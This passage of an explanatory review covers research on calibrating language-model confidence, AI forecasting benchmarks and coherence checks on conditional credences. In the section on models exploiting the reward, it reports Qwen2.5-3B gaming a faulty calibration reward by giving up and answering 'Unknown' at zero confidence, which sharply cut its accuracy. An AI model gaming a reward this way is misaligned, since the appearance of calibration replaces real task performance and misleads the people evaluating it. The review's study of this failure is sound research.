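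Outside the training subject, the calibration error was about half of what training on correctness alone produced, but at 0.21 and 0.25 it was still large, as the researchers acknowledge. Anyone who assumed that the HotpotQA error of 0.03 applied to other subjects would trust the model too much.

A separate model can also estimate confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness. On mathematics, it matched the calibration error of the Brier-trained model (0.10) and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78. Its calibration error outside mathematics was worse, at 0.33, and running two models takes more compute.

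The prompt to discuss possible mistakes contributed less than the reward. Adding it to the correctness-only model reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the discussion. The benefit of the Brier reward over correctness-only training also varied between models. The calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

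The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly require a model's confidences in competing answers to be coherent. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidences in the different answers it gave to a question usually added up to about 1. On other subjects they often added up to more, and the model could still assign high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

### Stated thresholds and penalties for errors

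Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose changing the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks models by these scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

They suggest that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it expects

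p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.)

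Under this scheme, the model never has to write a probability. Its decision to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold, but repeating the question with different thresholds narrows the range. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for answering when confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Researchers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

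The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, so they responded to the stated penalty. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

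The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, it improved the scores of all four models at every threshold. (At a threshold of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

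Thresholds and calibration rewards are closely related. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a stated confidence of 0.7 as a decision to answer at every threshold below 0.7 and abstain at every threshold above it. They prove that adding up the threshold scores, using any positive weights that keep the sums finite, gives a reward that favours both accuracy and honest confidence. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, the sum equals the reward from Damani's formula, so at a confidence of 0.7 a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49.

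### When models exploit the reward

Tan and colleagues also tested what happens when the weights are wrong. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest report is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On such questions the model would earn more reward by giving a wrong answer at zero confidence. For an equally weighted logarithmic penalty, they put the break-even point at about 0.65.

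Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model in the same family as Damani's, was trained on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
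| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is consistent with the model giving up mainly where it was likely to fail, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These results show that the loophole can matter, although Damani and colleagues had suggested that it might not on many realistic tasks.

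The faulty rewards do not always reduce accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, both reduced it to almost zero at every level of difficulty, but on another, the double Brier penalty made hardly any difference, even on hard problems that the model got right less than a third of the time. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model learns to give up. Their practical fix for the logarithmic penalty was to shrink it to about a fifth of its size, which removes the incentive to give up unless the chance of success is below 1 in 203. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

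Rewards that are sound in this respect can still push confidence up or down. Damani's reward penalizes confidence that is 20 points too high as much as confidence that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed other such rewards that penalize one kind of error more than the other, and the trained models' average confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar distinction for forecasts of events. It notes that the logarithmic rule is especially sensitive at low probabilities, while another proper rule varies most near 50%.

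Accuracy can also fall when the reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly. On the easier problems in one mathematics set, training with such a reward, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, produced only 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. The proofs show which behaviour maximises the reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

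One obstacle is that a model may use only a narrow range of confidence values before training begins, and reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three recent open models and found that each gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, even though many of its answers were wrong.

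The paper proves that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states that value. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. By the paper's formula, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

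When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted among a few high confidence values until their average roughly matched its accuracy, but it did not learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had found that Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA, so the failure is not inevitable, but the improvement was much smaller than for Qwen2.5-7B.

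The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning starts. It samples fifty responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If thirty of the fifty are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that it sees many low-confidence examples. It learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not their reasoning. Across sixteen benchmarks and five methods of reinforcement learning, the paper reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead extends Damani's reward to include the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

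A lack of low-confidence examples also ruined an experiment by Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Cacioli wanted to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to state in a single response the confidence that repeated sampling would reveal. He registered the plan and the criteria for success before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target measures accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, rather than self-consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5%.

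The training set included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on mistakes. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by outputting 95% every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained again, which he labels as exploratory because it was not in the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from practice at writing percentages. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, and the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right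 22.3% of the time. The model had learned to separate its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones, but its stated confidence was far too extreme for both groups.

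## AI forecasts of real events

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. ConfidenceBench guards against this by keeping its questions private. Another safeguard is to ask about events that happen after the model's training data end. Waiting for events to happen can take months, so researchers often use past events that the model should not know about.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested AI forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A question "resolves" when Polymarket declares the outcome and pays the winners.

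### Three thousand betting questions

The researchers drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 that had resolved, covering subjects such as politics, sport, weather and cryptocurrencies. Half had resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025. The main results come from the later half. Six models, four of them versions of Claude and two from the older Qwen2.5 family, gave a probability for each question from the question alone, without web search or the market price.

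For comparison, the researchers used a hypothetical forecaster that ignores the questions and always states the base rate, the share that resolved "yes". Its Brier score on the later half was 0.216, which means the less common outcome occurred about 32% of the time. It has a slight advantage because a real forecaster would not know the base rate in advance.

| Model | Questions | Brier score | Base-rate score | Improvement |
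|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

All four Claude models did significantly better than the base rate, but their scores were only 11% to 15% lower. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from the base rate, and the smaller one did significantly worse.

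Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.017. This was one of five such comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that the newer model is worse.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a question's subject matters more than which Claude model answers it. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport. But the weather questions may have had more lopsided outcomes, which would lower any sensible forecaster's score, and the paper gives no base rates by subject. It also doesn't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, so it can't show how much better a well-informed forecaster would have done.

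### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The split of the Brier score mentioned in connection with ConfidenceBench comes from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. To use it, sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. If a group has stated probability p and the events in it happen with frequency f, its average squared error is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

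The first term is the cost of miscalibration. The second is the error that would remain if the forecaster had stated exactly f. Averaging over all the groups, weighted by size, gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Reliability** is the average of (p − f)². Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- **Resolution** is the average of (f − r)², where r is the overall share of events that happen. It is high when the groups have very different outcomes.
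- **Uncertainty** is r(1 − r), which depends only on the questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events a 20% chance, and 6 of them happen. It gives another 40 a 70% chance, and 24 happen. The observed frequencies are 10% in the first group, 60% in the second, and 30% overall. Both forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.16.

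A forecaster that always states the base rate has reliability and resolution terms of zero, so its score equals the uncertainty term. A model scores better than this only if its resolution term is larger than its reliability term. Li and colleagues report this decomposition for "Opus" but don't say which version.

| Component | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
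| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Perfect recalibration would have improved Opus's score on the later questions by only 0.012. Its main weakness was low resolution, meaning it was not very good at telling which events would happen.

Opus's raw score was better on the later questions because their outcomes were more lopsided and so easier to predict from the base rate alone. Its lead over the base rate shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

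### Questions that resolved before the training cutoff

Li and colleagues call the later half of the questions "post-cutoff", but the label is wrong for some of them. They split the questions at the same date for all the models, based on the earliest training cutoff among the four Claude models. They needed to use the latest cutoff to keep the answers out of every model's training data.

The problem is worst for Sonnet 4.6, whose training data run to January 2026. By the paper's counts, about 488 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions (42%) had resolved before then. For Opus 4.6, which has a cutoff of August 2025, about 51 of 1,501 questions had resolved before the cutoff. The problem does not affect the result for Opus 4.1, because its listed cutoff is March 2025. However, the researchers had to estimate the cutoffs of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 from release notes.

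There is little sign that Sonnet 4.6 benefited from outcomes it may have seen in training. It did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions both answered, and the Claude models did not do especially well on questions from before 2025, whose outcomes they could have seen. When the researchers varied the gap around the cutoff from 0 to 360 days for Opus, its score on later questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. But they don't give Sonnet 4.6's score on the 664 questions that resolved after its cutoff, so its 0.028 lead over the base rate may not reflect forecasting alone. Sonnet 4.6 also failed to give a usable answer to about 350 of the later questions, which may have been unusually hard or easy.

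### A forecaster that searches and keeps notes

The models in the Polymarket study had to rely on what they had learned in training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model research each question in up to ten steps. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist.) At each step, the model can search the web, read a page, fetch data or submit its final forecast. It also updates a written "belief state", which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

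One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and dropped to 5%, reasoning that attempts at renaming usually fail. Its estimate rose to 65% after it learned of President Trump's executive order. Its final forecast was 28%, because it reasoned that the site used fixed map images that might take years to update. The average over five runs was 57%, and the site did not make the change.

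Runs can differ this much because each follows its own path through the search results, so the system combines five of them. For the comparison with other systems, it averages their log-odds. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0 and 90% has about 2.2. If four runs give 95% and a fifth crashes and defaults to 50%, the ordinary average is 86%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 91%. Murphy found that averaging more runs improved the forecasts, while averaging in log-odds added only a small further gain.

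He tested the system on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute updates continuously. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half came from databases and asked, for example, whether a share price would be higher on a later date. The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

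The system scored 73.3 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model. A baseline with no language model scored 69.9 by copying the market's or site's forecast where one existed and using historical frequencies elsewhere. The system clearly beat the baseline on database questions, 62.7 to 58.3. Its lead on market questions, 83.8 to 81.5, could be due to chance.

The system's Brier score on market questions is 0.026, far below the Claude models' 0.18 to 0.19 on Polymarket. But this difference is poor evidence for the value of search, because copying the crowd's forecast alone scored 0.034 on Murphy's questions.

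The written belief state raised the overall score of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and that of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0, but it made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on market questions, less than it would have scored by copying the forecast in its prompt.

Murphy calls the system "Bayesian", but says nothing forces its updates to obey Bayes' theorem. He also tried applying the theorem explicitly, by having a model rate from 0 to 10 how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and having a program combine the ratings. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the model wrote its own probabilities. The ratings are only rough substitutes for the probabilities the theorem needs, so this is not a fair test of the theorem. The scores measure the quality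 of the final forecasts, not how accurately the model revises its credences.

All these questions were about past events, so a web search could reveal the answers. Murphy used several filters to prevent this, and a second model then checked the search results for one of the two sets of questions. It flagged 21 (1.5%) of the 1,377 results that had passed the filters, but these affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of earlier comparisons, cautions against treating tests on past events as proof that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, partly because of such leaks.

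### Platt scaling and coherence

For the comparison with other systems, Murphy also recalibrated the forecasts with a version of Platt scaling. The basic method replaces each forecast's log-odds with

a × (old log-odds) + b,

where a and b are the numbers that best fit past outcomes. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, which corresponds to odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 79%. A value of a below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and b moves all of them up or down. With b at zero, the method is the same as temperature scaling for a yes-or-no question.

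Murphy's hierarchical version adds a separate shift for each source of questions, because a model can be overconfident on questions from one source and underconfident on questions from another, as his was with Polymarket and the economic database DBnomics. A penalty on large shifts keeps the rule for each source close to the common rule unless the data strongly support a difference. Recalibration did not clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts overall. Even this result may be too favourable to the method, because the data used to fit the rule for one forecast could include the same question at other dates.

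Platt scaling can also make coherent forecasts incoherent. Suppose a model gives three candidates, one of whom must win, chances of 80%, 10% and 10%. Multiplying each forecast's log-odds by 0.6 changes these to about 70%, 21% and 21%. The new forecasts add up to 112%, which leaves the forecaster open to a Dutch book.

When b is zero, a yes-or-no pair remains coherent, since 90% and 10% become 79% and 21%. When b is 0.2, they become 82% and 25%, which total more than 100%. The adjustment can also make conditional credences incoherent. In the earlier bill example, the credences were 0.4 for the committee's approval, 0.3 for approval and passage together, and 0.75 for passage given approval. Multiplying their log-odds by 0.6 changes them to 0.44, 0.38 and 0.66. By the ratio formula, the first two now imply a conditional credence of about 0.85, not 0.66.

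One remedy is to adjust all the possibilities together. Raising 80%, 10% and 10% to the power of 0.6 and dividing each result by their total gives about 64%, 18% and 18%, which add up to 100%. But these differ from the probabilities that Platt scaling produced, so an exponent of 0.6 fitted to separate yes-or-no forecasts may no longer be right.

### Calibration in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena tests models on events that have not yet happened. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) reports results for 1,367 events from Kalshi, an American prediction market, that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each event can include many yes-or-no questions, such as whether each team will win a championship, and the full set contained 72,136 questions. Every model received the same news reports and current market prices. The paper excludes forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved,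 when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

They tested 23 models and highlight five of them. The market baseline in the table simply repeats the price.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
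| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error of the five but only the third-best Brier score. The market prices had the highest calibration error in the table, yet only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, by a difference well within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout was somewhat better calibrated than the market, but its Brier score was much worse.

Under Allan Murphy's formula, miscalibration of 4 percentage points in every group adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to a forecaster's Brier score. All the forecasters faced the same events, so a difference as large as the one between Llama and the market probably comes mainly from resolution. The comparison is approximate because the researchers averaged the Brier score within each event first, while their definition of calibration error pools individual questions and so gives more weight to events with many questions.

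The calibration errors were low, but the conditions were favourable. The models could see the market price and had only to improve on it. Sport made up 76% of the events, and the models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, a range where a forecaster can be well calibrated by recognising obvious long shots. Yang and colleagues tried betting one dollar on each question according to a model's forecast. Even GPT-5 got back only 94 cents per dollar on average, so its bets lost money despite its good calibration.

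### AI against human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On 20 April 2026, the superforecasters still led its leaderboard, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index of 70.9 against 67.9 for the best AI system, Cassi. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

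Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is serious. The human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust the scores for each question's difficulty, and the comparison depends more on that adjustment as time passes. The company's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and drawn from databases.

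*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market price they had received. As of 11 August, 442 of them had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the 527 forecasters tested. A newer version of Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. AI systems may therefore match people on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

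Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters on the same questions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the humans won:

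| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove that the two sides were equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about 6 points for either side. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie applies only to the best systems.

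AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. They finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches and notes that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident.

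A system that places high in these rankings isn't necessarily well calibrated. Someone relying on a 90% forecast also needs to know how often that system's 90% forecasts come true, and none of the rankings includes that figure.

The standings are also based on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on such questions, but says its skill at conditional forecasts is unproven.

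## Credences conditional on a stated assumption

Testing conditional forecasts against outcomes is slow, and it is impossible when the condition is never met. For example, if a committee rejects a bill, no outcome can test a forecast of what would follow its approval. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested language models without waiting for outcomes by asking them logically related questions and checking whether the answers were coherent.

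### Checking conditional credences for coherence

Their conditional check is the ratio formula with both sides multiplied by P(B):

P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B).

Suppose a model reports a credence of 0.6 in B, 0.3 in A assuming B, and 0.25 in A and B together. These credences are incoherent because the first two multiply to 0.18, not 0.25. This check doesn't show which of the three is wrong. Lowering P(A and B) to 0.18 would restore coherence, but so would raising P(A|B) to about 0.42 or P(B) to about 0.83.

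A bookmaker could exploit these credences with three trades at the model's own prices.

1. The model buys, for $25, a ticket worth $100 if A and B both happen.
2. The model sells, for $30, a ticket worth $100 if A happens as well as B, with the money back if B does not happen.
3. The model sells, for $18, a ticket worth $30 if B happens.

The model is now $23 ahead, but it must pay a net $30 whatever happens, so it loses $7 in every case. If A and B both happen, the $100 it collects on its own ticket covers the $100 it owes on the second, and it pays $30 on the third. If B happens without A, it pays only the $30 on the third. If B does not happen, it refunds $30.

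The expected-evidence check compares an ordinary credence with two conditional ones:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B).

Suppose a model gives B a credence of 0.6, and gives A a credence of 0.3 on the supposition that B happens and 0.1 on the supposition that it does not. Its credence in A should then be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22. However likely B is, P(A) has to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If the model gave A a credence of 0.35, it would have to lower that credence whether or not B happened, so it should lower it now.

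A forecaster can pass both checks without understanding how A and B are related. If it always reports P(A) as its answer for P(A|B), and P(A) times P(B) for the probability of both, its answers will satisfy both formulas exactly.

### The arbitrage metric

The $7 loss is a poor measure of the model's incoherence, because a bookmaker who doubled the stakes would win $14. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trades move the price. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln(q) − ln(p) dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it is false. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the model's prices.

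For the conditional check, let j be the forecaster's P(A|B) × P(B) and k its stated P(A and B). The guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(jk) + √((1 − j)(1 − k))].

With j = 0.18 and k = 0.25, this comes to about 0.007. The trader gets this amount by moving P(B) to 0.616, P(A|B) to 0.346 and P(A and B) to 0.213. These new prices are coherent, so they are also a possible repair.

Paleka and colleagues count a group of answers as a violation when the metric reaches 0.01. That is roughly the profit a bettor could make from someone who gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and its only rival a 60% chance. The worked example falls below this threshold, even though its credence in A and B is 7 percentage points too high.

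A second measure, called frequentist, tests whether a gap is too large to be explained by noise. The standard is a forecaster that estimates each probability by simulating the world 400 times and counting outcomes. The worked example scores about 0.131 against a limit of 0.129, so the same three answers that pass the first test narrowly fail this one.

The arbitrage metric penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. A forecaster that gives a claim 89% and its negation 1% scores about 0.057, more than five times the score of the forecaster whose two parties add up to 110%, although both totals are 10 points away from 100%. The metric also covers only a few questions at a time, so it can miss a Dutch book that appears only across a large set of forecasts.

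### How often models violated the checks

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

A language model rated 2,000 possible pairs of questions for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. This removed pairs such as the value of SpaceX and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. GPT-4o then wrote the combined and conditional questions, and a further step rejected any without the intended logical form. In one surviving group, the question is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, with no assumption, assuming Democrats hold a majority in the US House of Representatives after the 2026 elections, and assuming they do not. The forecasters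 saw each question separately, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives o1-mini's violation rates by the arbitrage metric, and the correlation between average violation and Brier score across all the forecasters that beat random guessing. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

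| Check | What it compares | Violations, forecasting sites | Violations, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not A | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A and A reworded | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A and something A implies | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | A, B, both | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | A, B, at least one | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
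| And-or | A, B, both, at least one | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | A, B without A, at least one | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | B, A given B, both | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | B, A given B, C given both, all three | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A, B, A given B, A given not B | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The rates cannot be used to rank the checks by difficulty, because the consequence, "and" and "or" checks require only that a probability stay within certain limits, which is easier than matching an exact figure. More than half of o1-mini's pairs also failed the paraphrase check, which involves no logic beyond recognising the same question in different words. Some of its conditional violations may therefore come from unstable answers rather than from how it handles conditions.

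Violations of the conditional check had the strongest correlation with the Brier score, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites. One possible reason is that low-effort answers fail this check. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlation is based on only 14 forecasters, several of which are the same model with different prompts, and it is the highest of the forty that the paper reports. The correlations for the conditional and chained checks are more convincing because they were at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and by both measures. By contrast, the correlation for the expected evidence check on forecasting-site questions was 0.20 by the arbitrage metric and 0.77 by the frequentist measure.

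The researchers acknowledge that better models also tend to be more coherent and more accurate. They correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on a general knowledge exam and got 0.55 for forecasting sites and 0.38 for news. The conditional check correlated more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did in both cases, so it probably measures something more specific than general ability. But the Brier scores may be unreliable. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests on past events in many ways.

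The researchers hope to use coherence to judge forecasts whose outcomes are years away, and they published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. It is still unknown whether coherence correlates with accuracy over such a long period.

### Correcting forecasts with arbitrage

The arbitrage calculation produces coherent prices, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as improved forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates a related one, gets the model's answers to both and returns the trader's price for the original. If the model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%, the corrected forecast for the claim is about 45%.

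Correcting a model's probabilities once does not guarantee that they are coherent. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. Correcting the original gives about 55%, but correcting the first paraphrase gives about 65%, so the two still differ by about 10 points. The researchers therefore ran up to four rounds of correction. With all ten checks, one round would have taken 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three checks. Repeated correction on the conditional check would also have required the probability of A given "B given C", which has no basis in probability theory.

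They applied the method to GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds; lower is better in every column.

| Corrected for | Average violation of that check | Conditional check | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
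| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The method worked on the checks it targeted, but correcting for negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini answers negated questions badly, and the correction mixes those answers into better ones.

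The expected-evidence correction looks more promising, since it improved all ten checks on average and also the Brier score. The researchers do not count this as clear evidence, and their table has no margins of error. The gain may also come from pooling several answers, which improves forecasts even when nobody enforces coherence, as Murphy found with repeated runs of his system. Coherence on one check did not reliably lead to coherence on the others, or to accuracy.

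### Conditional credences that nobody stated

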